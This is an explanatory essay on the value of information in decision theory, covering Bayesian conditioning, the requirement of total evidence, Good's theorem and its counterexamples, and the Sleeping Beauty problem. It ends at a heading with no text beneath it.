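# The value of information and whether an agent should ever ignore what it knows

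## Conditioning, total evidence and the question of what to ignore

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have written about it for about a century, and most of their work supports the view that an agent should use everything it knows, because free information can improve a decision and should never be expected to make it worse. Information is free in this sense if getting it takes no money or time and forfeits no opportunities. In some cases, however, an agent that ignores a fact it knows does better than one that uses it. Some of these cases involve memory loss, others involve people who can predict what the agent will choose, and philosophers disagree about what they show.

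Ordinary cases are uncontroversial. Suppose a doctor wants to judge whether a fifty-year-old patient has a certain disease. Two percent of people that age have it, and the doctor also knows that this patient's blood test came back positive. The 2% figure is correct for fifty-year-olds in general, but the doctor would plainly be wrong to keep quoting it for this patient, because it leaves out the test result.

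### Conditioning

The standard way to take the test into account is conditioning. Call the hypothesis that the patient has the disease H, and the positive result E. The prior, P(H), is the probability of H before the result comes in, here 0.02. The posterior is the probability afterwards. To condition on E is to replace the prior by the earlier probability of H given E, which one can work out from Bayes' theorem:

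P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. Of 1,000 fifty-year-olds, 20 have the disease, and 18 of those test positive. Of the other 980, 49 test positive. So 18 of the 67 people who test positive have the disease, and the doctor's probability should rise from 2% to 18/67, or about 27%. If the result had been negative, it should have fallen to 2/933, or about 0.2%.

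If the doctor is unsure what the result was, perhaps because the printout is smudged, a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey is to average the two posteriors, weighting each by how likely its result now looks. A doctor who is 80% sure that the smudged result reads "positive" should end up with a probability of about 22%.

### The requirement of total evidence

Conditioning is a rule for updating on a given piece of evidence. It doesn't specify which evidence to use, and the choice affects the result. In *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, Suppes (1966) gives the example of a man called Jones. Given that Jones is between fifty and sixty, the probability that he will live another fifteen years is r. Given that he is between fifty-five and sixty-five, it is a lower number, s. If both descriptions are true of Jones, we seem to have proved that one event has two different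 probabilities.

The usual answer goes back to Rudolf Carnap. His 1950 book set out the requirement of total evidence, which says that anyone who applies inductive logic to an actual situation must condition on all the evidence available. We know that Jones is between fifty-five and sixty, so neither r nor s is the probability to use. Carnap's explanation of probability contains the same restriction. If a hypothesis has probability 3/5 on certain evidence, then 3/5 is the degree to which it would be reasonable for someone to believe it if they had that evidence and "no other relevant knowledge".

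According to *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, he assigned the requirement of total evidence to the methodology of induction, the rules for using the logic, rather than to the logic itself. He held that a statement of the form "the probability of H given E is r" is true or false by virtue of the rules of a language, much as a theorem is. One cannot derive the requirement from such statements, so it is fair to ask what else supports it.

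In 1957, A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on all our evidence to one based on only part of it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs his example. You are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. You know that the champion jockey will ride it, and on that evidence alone the probability that it wins is p1. You also know much more about the horse and the race, and on all your evidence the probability is p2. Everyone would rather bet by p2. But if probability is a logical relation between statements, then p1 and p2 are both correct, each relative to its own evidence, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

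Before Ayer, John Maynard Keynes had called a closely related question "highly perplexing" in 1921. Ten years later, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson put the problem clearly with the example of a playing card lying face down on a table. Somebody drew the card from a full pack, so the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. You then notice a mark on its back, and you know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards. Both 3/13 and 1/5 are right relative to something you know, and Hosiasson asked why we are more satisfied with the second.

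One reply is that people whose beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, need no separate requirement to use all their evidence. If the doctor is certain of E, then P(E) = 1, so P(H) = P(H | E). A coherent doctor who is certain of the positive result therefore already gives the disease a probability of 27%. Suppes held this view, and thought that the puzzle about Jones came from using the same probabilities before and after the evidence arrives. He also doubted the requirement because people forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and because deductive logic has no such rule.

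Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, finds this too quick, and I.e. coherence does leave a gap.

 

In Schurz's example, it rains on one day in five in a sunny region, so the probability of rain tomorrow is 20%. The barometer has fallen, which raises the probability to 95%. Someone who hopes for a dry day cannot coherently be certain that the barometer fell and keep the probability of rain at 20%, but the laws of probability allow them to become less sure that it fell. Schurz adds that real people estimate probabilities from the few cues they call to mind, so requiring them to recall all the relevant ones is a substantial demand. He concludes that the requirement of total evidence needs its own justification, and he looks for one in how following it affects people's decisions.

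### Three questions

When an agent has a decision to make, three questions are easy to confuse: whether to gather information, whether to believe in accordance with the information it has, and whether to let its act depend on that information.

We can choose what information to gather. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that we often put ourselves in a position to learn some things and miss others, as when we look out of the window instead of at the forecast on television. Gathering information may take time or money, so it can be sensible not to do it. But these are not reasons to ignore information we already have. A patient may reasonably turn down an expensive test, but if a nurse mentions the result anyway, the price of the test is no reason for the patient to keep their old probability. Keynes took a maxim about gathering information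 from Locke, that we must get all the information we can, and one about using it from Bernoulli, that we must take into account all the information we have.

Schurz uses a numerical example to show how the best act can depend on information. Carrying an umbrella is worth 3 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. At a 20% chance of rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so it is better to leave it. At 95%, the expected value is 2.8, so it is better to take it. If rain were only a slight nuisance, leaving the umbrella at home could still be best after the same change in belief.

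The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. His proof is about gathering evidence through an observation one could make, whereas Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has. Torsell reports Good's reply that one can think of one's evidence as a kind of record, so that consulting it is also an observation, and a nearly free one. Graves (1989) makes the order in time explicit, reading Good as starting from the evidence a person already has and treating future evidence on the same model. On either reading, the comparison with a record is limited, because a person who has read the record and remembers it can no longer choose to leave it unread, and must still decide what to do with what it contains.

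### Three ways of ignoring a fact

"Ignoring" a fact is just as ambiguous. It can mean forgetting the fact. It can mean remembering the fact but not conditioning on it, as when you know the barometer has fallen and still put the chance of rain at 20%. Or it can mean conditioning on the fact but not acting on it, as when you put the chance of rain at 95% but leave your umbrella behind because you have resolved never to carry one.

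Only the person who knows about the barometer and still puts the probability of rain at 20% violates the requirement of total evidence. Someone who has forgotten the barometer has less evidence, and may be conditioning correctly on what remains. The person who puts the probability at 95% and goes out without an umbrella has the right probability, but perhaps a bad rule for when to carry an umbrella. An example in which someone benefits from "ignoring" a fact therefore proves little until we know which of these things the person did.

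Schurz discusses a practical case, rules against discrimination, which require an employer to leave an applicant's sex out of the relevant evidence and so seem to conflict with the requirement of total evidence. He answers that sex is at most an indirect sign of how well someone will do a job. Once the employer conditions on the qualities that directly cause good work, sex makes no further difference to the probability that the applicant will do the job well. This is persuasive where the employer can observe those qualities. Where the employer can observe them only poorly, an indirect sign may still carry some information, and a defender of the rules would do better to say that they limit what the employer may find out or what the hiring decision may depend on. Neither limit requires the employer to form beliefs as if they didn't know something they do know.

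### Policies and theories of choice

A policy is a rule, adopted in advance, for what to do after each possible observation. "Take the umbrella if the barometer has fallen, otherwise leave it" is a policy. So is "leave it whatever the barometer reads", which ignores the information. An agent can choose the best policy before looking at the barometer or the best act after looking. In the umbrella case, both methods lead to the same behaviour.

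They can lead to different behaviour when one person's choice is connected with another's, though the behaviour then also depends on what one means by the best act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the best act is the one with the best expected effects, while under evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the act one would be gladdest to learn one had chosen. Winkler, in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, illustrates the difference with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose the prisoners are identical twins who do not much care for each other but have always made the same decisions in the same situations. Under CDT each twin confesses, since his confession has no effect on his brother's choice. Under EDT each stays silent, because his silence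 would be welcome evidence that his brother is staying silent too.

### Self-locating information

The examples so far, a blood test, a barometer and a card, have involved facts about what the world is like. Self-locating information is about who, where or when one is. A hiker with a perfect map can still be lost because she doesn't know where she is on it. Some philosophers doubt that the ordinary laws of probability can handle such statements, since "it is Monday" can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

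Two rules for handling such information have become standard, and they give different answers in the following hypothetical case. Someone tosses a fair coin, creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails, and puts each in a separate room. You know all this, and that you are one of the people she created. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they contain. Tails contains ten and heads contains one, so the probability of tails is 10/11. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one reasons as if one had been drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen class. If that class is everybody she created, the draw was certain to pick one of them either way, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2.

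Now suppose you know that the only room is red if the coin lands heads, and that exactly one of the ten rooms is red if it lands tails. You then find that your room is red. Under SSA, this finding was certain given heads and had a one in ten chance given tails, so the probability of tails drops to 1/11. Under SIA, the probability of tails becomes 1/2, because each hypothesis now contains exactly one observer in your situation.

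### Sleeping Beauty

The best-known problem about self-locating information is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga brought to wide attention in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday. After each waking they put her back to sleep, and she forgets having been awake. She knows all this in advance, but nobody tells her what day it is. When she wakes, how probable should she think it that the coin landed heads?

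Philosophers call those who answer 1/2 halfers and those who answer 1/3 thirders. Their arguments are mostly about whether Beauty learns anything by waking up, given that she was sure on Sunday that she would wake at least once. Winkler counts about a hundred articles on the problem. He also makes a passing remark that matters for the value of information: whatever probability Beauty gives to heads, she can always work out her best strategy for the whole experiment and bet accordingly. He adds that her probabilities ought to be reliable guides.

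These two thoughts support different conclusions about cases in which an agent conditions on everything it knows, takes the act that then looks best, and predictably ends up with less than an agent that ignored one of the facts. If probabilities ought to guide action reliably, the loss is a reason to think that the first agent had the wrong probability, and that conditioning on all one's evidence is sometimes a mistake. If the agent could have kept its probability and followed a better policy, the loss is evidence only against its way of choosing acts. The dispute over these cases is about which diagnosis is correct.

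## Why free information should never hurt

At least five people proved some version of the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The earliest was the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who sketched it in the 1920s on two manuscript pages that he never published, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Hosiasson published a proof in 1931, in the paper with the marked playing card, but philosophers paid it little attention, and Torsell presented it in 2024 as a neglected forerunner. David Blackwell extended the result in 1951, and Leonard Savage proved a form of it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), whose account of rational choice became the standard one. Philosophers usually cite Good's three-page note of 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence".

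Good wrote the note as an answer to Ayer. Good's theorem compares choosing at once with learning something first and then choosing.

Pettigrew thinks the real contribution was the definition behind this comparison. The value of a piece of information is the value of what you would choose after learning it. On a wet day, a forecast that makes you take an umbrella is worth whatever having the umbrella is worth to you that day. Hosiasson also used the definition to compare sources of information. If learning the temperatures in both Baltimore and Boston costs the same as learning the temperature in Baltimore alone, buying both is never worse.

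### A test before a choice

Suppose someone has to choose between two acts, A and B, without knowing whether the world is in state S1 or S2. S1 has probability 0.6 and S2 has probability 0.4. A is worth 10 in S1 and nothing in S2, while B is worth 12 in S2 and nothing in S1. If she decides now, she should choose A, because its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and B's is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8.

Suppose she can first run a free test, which gives the right answer 80% of the time in either state. The table splits the expected value of each act between the two possible test results. For example, the probability that S1 is true and the test indicates S1 is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A yields 10 in that case, which adds 4.8 to its expected value.

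| | Test indicates S1 | Test indicates S2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| B | 0.96 | 3.84 | 4.8 |

If she decides now, she has to pick one row for both columns. Running the test first lets her pick the larger number in each column, which gives 4.8 + 3.84 = 8.64. The value of the information is the difference between this total and the best single row's total, which is 2.64.

If she conditions on the result, she will pick A when the test indicates S1, because the probability of S1 rises to 6/7 and A is worth about 8.6 against 1.7 for B. She will pick B when the test indicates S2, because the probability of S1 drops to 3/11 and B is worth about 8.7 against 2.7 for A.

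The test can also lead her to a worse choice. With probability 0.12, the world is in S1 but the test indicates S2, so she switches to B and misses the 10 that A would have paid. With probability 0.32, the world is in S2 and the test indicates S2, so switching gains her 12. On average, the switch gains 3.84 − 1.2 = 2.64. Pettigrew warns against thinking the theorem is obvious because true information always improves a decision, since true information can mislead. The theorem is about expected value before looking, when the expected gain from helpful information outweighs the expected loss from misleading information.

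A poor test may be worth nothing. If it were right only 55% of the time, A would still be the better act after either result, and her expected value with the test would be 6.

### The proof

The general proof follows the table. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s, and e for a possible observation. The value of deciding now is the expected value of the best single act:

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

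Exactly one of the possible observations will occur, so P(s) is the sum of P(s and e) over all of them. Let g(a, e) stand for Σₛ P(s and e) u(a, s), which is the number in row a and column e of the table. The value of deciding now is then a maximum of sums:

maxₐ Σₑ g(a, e)

If the agent looks first and observes e, she conditions on it and picks the act that is best by her new probabilities. Before looking, she doesn't know what e will be, so she weights each case by its probability:

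Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

P(e) is the same whichever act she takes, so one can move it inside the maximum, and P(e) × P(s | e) is just P(s and e). The value of looking and then deciding is therefore a sum of maxima:

Σₑ maxₐ g(a, e)

Let a* be the best act by her present probabilities. For each observation e, the largest value of g(a, e) is at least g(a*, e), because she can still choose a*. Summing over the observations shows that the value of looking is at least the value of a*. It is greater if some observation with positive probability would make another act better than a*.

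Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing among several tax regimes to maximise the nation's total income. If it can pick the best regime for each state, the total will be at least as high as under any uniform regime.

Savage's sure-thing principle leads to the same conclusion. Savage imagined a businessman considering buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Similarly, whatever the agent learns, she will think the choice she then makes is at least as good as the one she would have made without the information. She should therefore be willing to learn it before she knows what it is.

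Ramsey drew the theorem as a curve. In the example, if p is the probability of S1, the value of the best act is the larger of 10p and 12(1 − p), which forms a V when plotted against p. The test moves p from 0.6 to either 6/7 or 3/11. Their average, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 0.6. But the average height of the V at those two points, with the same weights, is 8.64, compared with 6 at p = 0.6.

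This picture helps show how few assumptions the theorem needs. Graves extended it to uncertain evidence, such as the smudged printout. Skyrms goes further and drops any description of what the agent observes. He requires only that her present probability for a claim, conditional on her later giving it probability x, is x. Ulysses doesn't meet this condition when he sails towards the sirens. He expects their song to convince him that the rocks are harmless, but supposing that it will doesn't make him think now that they are any safer.

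### The best policy

The example has four policies. "Always A" is worth 6 and "always B" is worth 4.8. Choosing A when the test indicates S1 and B when it indicates S2 is worth 8.64, and doing the reverse is worth 2.16. Choosing the best act after each observation produces the best policy.

Choosing the best act after each observation gives the best overall policy if the payoff after an observation depends only on the state and on the act taken after that observation. If f(e) is the act that a policy prescribes after e, the policy is worth Σₑ g(f(e), e), where g(f(e), e) is the contribution from observation e. Each term contains only one of the policy's prescriptions, so maximising each term separately maximises the sum.

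If the payoff in one column depends on the choice in another, the terms are no longer separate. Suppose that when the test indicates S1, someone adds a bonus of 5 if they can tell that the agent would have chosen A had it indicated S2. The test indicates S1 with probability 0.56, so "always A" is now worth 6 + 2.8 = 8.8, more than the 8.64 from following the test. But if the test does indicate S2, B is still worth about 8.7 and A about 2.7, because the bonus is no longer available. The best policy is therefore to choose A whatever the test indicates, even though B is the better act once the test has indicated S2. The counterfactual mugging case has the same structure.

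Where the payoffs do separate, conditioning is also the best way to revise one's beliefs. Pettigrew credits this result to Peter Brown, who in 1976 compared plans for changing one's probabilities in response to evidence. Among plans that respond the same way whenever the evidence is the same, none has a higher expected payoff than planning to condition on whatever one learns.

Treating a choice as a choice of policy also explains why information is valuable. In Pettigrew's account, information makes a new option available. If a broker already sold a contract that pays what A pays when the test indicates S1 and what B pays when it indicates S2, the agent could buy it without learning the result, and learning the result would add nothing.

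### What the theorem assumes

The agent must be certain that she will condition on what she observes and then choose the best act by her new probabilities. Skyrms gives two examples in which she can't be certain of this. In one, a captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her condition on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. In the other, she is a compulsive loser who conditions correctly and then picks the worst act available. Milder doubts about her future reasoning can also make it sensible to turn down information.

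She also needs precise probabilities. If she can say only that the probability of S1 is between 0.4 and 0.8, then A is worth between 4 and 8 and B between 2.4 and 7.2. There may then be no best act, and the proof relies on there being one. Some rules for choosing with imprecise probabilities lead people to refuse free information.

Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the agent doesn't know which decision she will face, provided that learning which decision it is also counts as information and she conditions on it before choosing.

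Getting the information must not change the states or the payoffs. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello answers that he lit it a little while ago to check. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel for its suspense, so she has good reason not to find out who the villain is, even from a free plot summary. According to the post, she would learn both who the villain is and that she knows it, and knowing it spoils the book. One could instead say that the summary isn't really free, because reading it takes away the suspense.

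The probabilities of the states must not depend on the act either. This is true by construction in Savage's theory, but not under EDT, where an act can be evidence about the state without affecting it. The usual illustration is Newcomb's problem. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing in it if she predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Skyrms supposes that you may look inside the opaque box first, and that the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. If you follow EDT, you would take both boxes after looking, whatever you saw. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so you would rather not look. Pettigrew reports a 2024 proof by Michael Nielsen that, in a broad family of theories that includes EDT, only certain versions of CDT always favour free information.

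Skyrms argues that the theorem holds for CDT in general. The blog post gives two cases meant to show that it doesn't, both involving other people reacting to the agent. In one, you can look out of the window to see whether it is raining before you choose between a black box and a white box. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. You think the two predictions are equally likely, so without looking you would take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. After looking, you would be confident that she had predicted it and would take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your present probabilities.

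In the post's other case, a psychologist has put $1 in whichever box she thinks you would take if you had no evidence favouring either. Someone who saw her do it offers you a note naming the box with the money, and you are 90% confident it is right. If you leave the note unread, you can expect to get the dollar. If you read it, you will take the box it names, and your chance of getting the dollar drops to 90%.

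These cases don't refute the theorem as Skyrms states it. In the window case, you learn that you looked as well as whether it is raining, and it is the looking that changes your mind about the boxes. In the other case, your choice without the note is already connected with where the money is, so you can't value that choice by fixing the probabilities of the states and comparing acts. But in both cases the agent pays nothing to look and looking doesn't change what is in the boxes, so it would be easy to think the theorem applied.

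### The unmarked clock

The proof also requires the possible observations to form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true in any situation, as with a positive and a negative test result. Ahmed and Salow argue that the things we can learn by ordinary looking often don't form a partition, and they use an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to show that looking can then be a mistake.

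A clock has no marks on its face and one hand, which may point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. At a glance, you can reliably tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points at 53, you learn that it points at 52, 53 or 54. If it points at 52, you learn that it points at 51, 52 or 53. Both claims are true when the hand points at 52 or 53, so the things you might learn overlap.

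You can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even, at 60 cents each. Before looking, you think odd and even are equally likely, so neither bet is worth its price. Suppose you look, and the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions you can't rule out are even, so you give "even" a probability of 2/3, buy that bet and lose. If the hand is at an even number, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You know all this in advance, so you know looking will cost you 60 cents.

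You could correct for this after looking if you knew exactly what you had learned. For example, from knowing that you had learned "51, 52 or 53", you could infer that the hand was at 52, because you learn exactly that in no other position. But then a glance would tell you the exact position, which is implausible. Ahmed and Salow conclude that you can have evidence without knowing that it is the evidence you have.

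Many philosophers would reject this conclusion. Ahmed and Salow answer that they don't need to settle the dispute, since a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. They also think you could act on probabilities that you don't know you have, and cite an old story about a dog that comes to a fork with three paths, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and runs down the third. The dog acts rationally on its belief without having any beliefs about its beliefs.

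A more practical objection is that a glance should make you most confident of the middle position. If you gave 52 a probability of 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each, you would bet correctly. Ahmed and Salow reply that looking still leads you to bet badly, at some price for the bets, whenever each neighbour gets more than 1/4. To make such probabilities plausible, they imagine someone who guesses the position many times, is right one time in three and is never out by more than one. But that record also fits someone whose guesses are scattered at random around the truth. If she guesses 52, and the hand is equally likely to be at 51, 52 or 53, then it is at an odd number two times in three, and betting on odd is sensible. Looking at the clock leads to bad bets only if what you learn is always centred on the truth and you can't exploit that fact.

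Even so, whether looking does harm depends on the bet. Pettigrew points out that looking helps if the bet is on which half of the clock face the hand is in. He thinks conditioning is still the right response to a look at the clock, and that someone who will bet on odd or even shouldn't look. Others find it too strange that a rational person could foresee becoming confident of a falsehood. Some of them deny that such evidence is possible, and some propose another rule for updating. One such rule is to condition on having received the evidence, and not on the evidence itself. Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that this rule does best in expectation even when the observations overlap. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone looking at the clock could follow it.

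The theorem doesn't require a partition. John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 that it also holds under three conditions: what one learns is always true; any two things one might learn are either incompatible or one implies the other; and in every situation one's evidence leaves open, what one would have learned implies what one has in fact learned. Some philosophers hold that a person who meets a real human being learns that the other has a mind, while a person who meets a perfect imitation learns nothing either way. Such evidence, unlike the clock's, meets all three conditions, so it is still worth having.

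### Aversion to risk

In their other counterexample, Ahmed and Salow accept that the observations form a partition and challenge the theory of choice. The example is based on choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between a gamble that pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and a safer one that pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. Most people prefer the chance of $5 million. In the second choice, both gambles also pay $1 million on tickets 12 to 100, so the safer gamble pays $1 million for certain, and most people prefer it.

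These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, since tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to the comparison in either choice. Suppose someone with these preferences can find out, before choosing, whether the ticket is higher than 11. If it is, her pick makes no difference. If it isn't, both choices are now between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. If she would then prefer the chance of $5 million, looking would lead her to take a gamble that she now rejects in the choice that originally offered a certain $1 million. If she would prefer the certain $1 million, looking would lead her to take a gamble that she now rejects in the other choice. So in at least one of the choices, she would rather not look.

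Whether this counts against the theorem or the preferences is an old dispute. Such a person would pay a bookmaker a dollar to withhold free information, which looks irrational. Her defenders reply that no such bookmakers exist. They also deny that she wastes the dollar, since she knows she wouldn't choose the gamble she now wants if she looked, so she could never have had that gamble for free. Ahmed and Salow don't take sides. They add that one can't defend the sure-thing principle by appealing to the value of free information, because a little evidence can move one's probabilities away from the truth, and the two sides disagree about how much that risk matters.

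If a government cares about equality between states as well as total income, choosing the best tax regime for each state separately can produce a worse result overall. A person with Allais's preferences similarly cares about how her payoffs are spread over the possibilities, and choosing the best act after each observation ignores that spread.

### Making one's act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle, Conditionality, which states that a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. Here, doing the same thing whatever the answer counts as a form of dependence. In the example with A and B, the principle implies that choosing from the four policies is at least as good as choosing from the two acts. This is hard to deny, because "always A" and "always B" are among the four. The argument requires only that the agent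 can rank her options consistently, and a person with Allais's preferences can.

The agent can make her bets depend on the answer without learning it. If a computer places them, she can program it to bet one way if the coin is made of copper and another way if it isn't.

Getting from Conditionality to Good's theorem requires two more assumptions. The first is that looking answers a question fixed in advance, and the second is that looking and then choosing has the same result as choosing the best policy. The clock example violates the first, because the things you might learn overlap. Allais's preferences violate the second. If someone with these preferences is offered the certain million, the policy she now most prefers is to take it whatever the ticket is, but after looking at the ticket she may not take it.

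Conditionality is safe partly because it is so weak, and it doesn't tell an agent whether to look at the clock. To decide, she has to work out which policy looking would lead her to follow. Here she would bet on odd when the number is even and on even when it is odd, which is worse than not betting.

### How much information can be worth

In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask how much an agent could gain at most from a piece of information. They define the information's value as the ratio of the best expected payoff with it to the best expected payoff without it. They then maximize this ratio over all nonnegative payoffs, so the result depends only on the structure of the decision and not on the particular payoffs.

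Their example is a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. The buyer can buy it or decline, and an inspection would reveal whether it is a lemon. Suppose that buying a good car and declining a lemon are each worth 1, and the other outcomes are worth nothing. Without the inspection, the buyer gets 1/2 on average whatever she does. With it she gets 1, so the ratio is 2. No other payoffs make the ratio higher, because an uninformed buyer can always pick whichever act contributes more to the informed total, which gives her at least half of it. In the example with A and B, the ratio is 8.64/6 = 1.44. Even a perfect test would raise the average payoff only to 10.8, and the ratio to 1.8.

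The ratio is never less than 1, because an agent who can tell more situations apart can still follow any strategy she could before. As with Conditionality, this compares sets of policies and assumes that she will carry out the best one. Berker and colleagues prove that, for agents who remember everything they have seen and done, the largest gain from perfect information is always a whole number.

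Restoring a lost memory can improve a player's results by a factor that isn't a whole number. In one problem, chance picks one of five starting points arranged in a ring, and the player must later make choices after forgetting where she started. Neighbouring starting points require opposite choices, so without her memory she can succeed from at most two of the five. With it she can succeed from all five, which is 5/2 times as many.

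The analysis excludes problems in which an agent can face the same decision twice without telling the two occasions apart. With several players, the ratio can fall below 1, since more memory can hurt a player whose opponent responds to it.

### Accuracy

People also want accurate beliefs for their own sake. In 1997 Graham Oddie proved a version of the theorem in which the payoff is the accuracy of one's probabilities. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is based on the squared difference between the probability one gives to a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. In the example with A and B, the expected squared error about S1 is 0.24 before the test and about 0.16 after it. The test that was right only 55% of the time was useless for choosing between A and B, but it would still reduce the expected error slightly.

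The proof works for any measure of accuracy on which a coherent person expects her own probabilities to do better than any other particular set. She can still expect a plan that gives her different probabilities in different situations to do better than her present ones, because she doesn't know in advance which probabilities the evidence will lead her to.

As with payoffs, learning improves accuracy only in expectation. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who thinks the chance of sun is 10%, of wind 40% and of rain 50%, when it is actually sunny. She learns, correctly, that it is sunny or windy. Her probability for sun rises to 20% and for wind to 80%. Her Brier score, where higher means more accurate, falls from about 0.593 to 0.573 because she is now so confident of wind.

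Whether it is better to look can also depend on whether the goal is accuracy or payoff. If someone starts with no idea where the hand of the unmarked clock is, a glance improves the expected accuracy of her beliefs about its position but makes her lose a bet on whether that position is odd or even. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved a counterpart of Brown's result for accuracy, showing that when the possible observations form a partition, planning to condition on them maximises expected accuracy.

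### Facts one already has

Good's theorem compares looking at free information with not looking, using the probabilities of someone who doesn't yet know the result. It therefore doesn't quite establish the value-of-information intuition that ignoring a known fact can only make one's decisions worse.

Someone who already knows that the test indicates S2 is in a different position. By her new probabilities, B is better than A, but this follows from the rule to maximise expected value, without any theorem. Ayer wanted to know why she should use those probabilities instead of her old ones. Brown's result comes closer to answering this. Before the test, conditioning on its outcome was the best plan she could make, so she departs from that plan if she now ignores the outcome.

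This is a good reason only if the best plan before the test matches the best act after it. The two differ when there is a bonus of 5 for people who would choose A whatever the test indicated. Before the test, she should plan to ignore it, but afterwards she should choose B if it indicates S2. The proof depends on payoffs that separate, so it can't settle whether she should stick to the plan or choose B.

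The theorem also assumes there was a time when the agent didn't have the information and could have chosen without it. That is true of the blood test and the barometer, but nobody could ever have decided whether to find out about their own existence. The proof assigns each state of the world a single observation and a single choice, but if Sleeping Beauty's coin lands tails, she wakes twice in the same world and may have to choose both times.

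## How the demand to use all one's evidence leads to anthropic verdicts

An anthropic verdict is a probability for a hypothesis based on the fact that one exists, is awake or is a particular observer. Defenders of such verdicts often say that they are only applying the requirement of total evidence. They argue that you know you exist, so you should condition on that fact, just as a doctor should condition on a blood test. The most familiar example is the Sleeping Beauty problem.

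### Whether Beauty learns anything

When Beauty wakes, there are three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Elga argues that the probability of heads is 1/3 by comparing these in pairs. If someone told her that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, because the two wakings seem the same to her. So tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday are equally probable. If someone told her instead that it was Monday, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers wake her on Monday in either case and could leave the toss until Monday night. So heads-Monday and tails-Monday are equally probable too. All three possibilities therefore have probability 1/3.

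David Lewis replied in 2001 that only new relevant evidence can change Beauty's probability for heads, and that she gets none. She was certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so heads stays at 1/2. Lewis agreed that tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday are equally probable, so each gets 1/4. If someone then tells Beauty it is Monday, she can rule out tails-Tuesday, and her probability for heads rises to 2/3. This is hard to believe if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet. Lewis accepted it because he thought that learning she is not now in the future gives Beauty evidence about the future.

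Other halfers, known as double halfers, think Beauty's credence in heads should stay at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. They have to give up ordinary conditioning on "it is Monday", which would raise her credence in heads above 1/2 because it removes some of the probability of tails but none of the probability of heads.

Elga, too, thought that Beauty gets no new information when she wakes. He held that her probability for heads should fall to 1/3 anyway, because her position in time has become relevant to what she should think about the coin.

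Later thirders did look for such evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, discusses an argument that several of them, including Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, have given. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, and erase her memory in between. If it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads, they give her a signal shortly after she wakes. On waking, she should give each of the four combinations of coin and day a probability of 1/4. When no signal comes, she can rule out heads-Tuesday. Three possibilities remain, and her probability of heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

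Almost everyone accepts this reasoning about the signal. Thirders say that the original problem is the same, except that Beauty rules out heads-Tuesday by noticing that she is awake. A halfer has to find a relevant difference. One candidate is that Beauty can wonder, while awake, whether a signal will come, but not whether she is awake. Joel Pust has argued that she therefore can't give heads-Tuesday any probability to begin with. Schwarz answers that she might be dreaming on Tuesday rather than unconscious.

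### Conditioning on something one has always known

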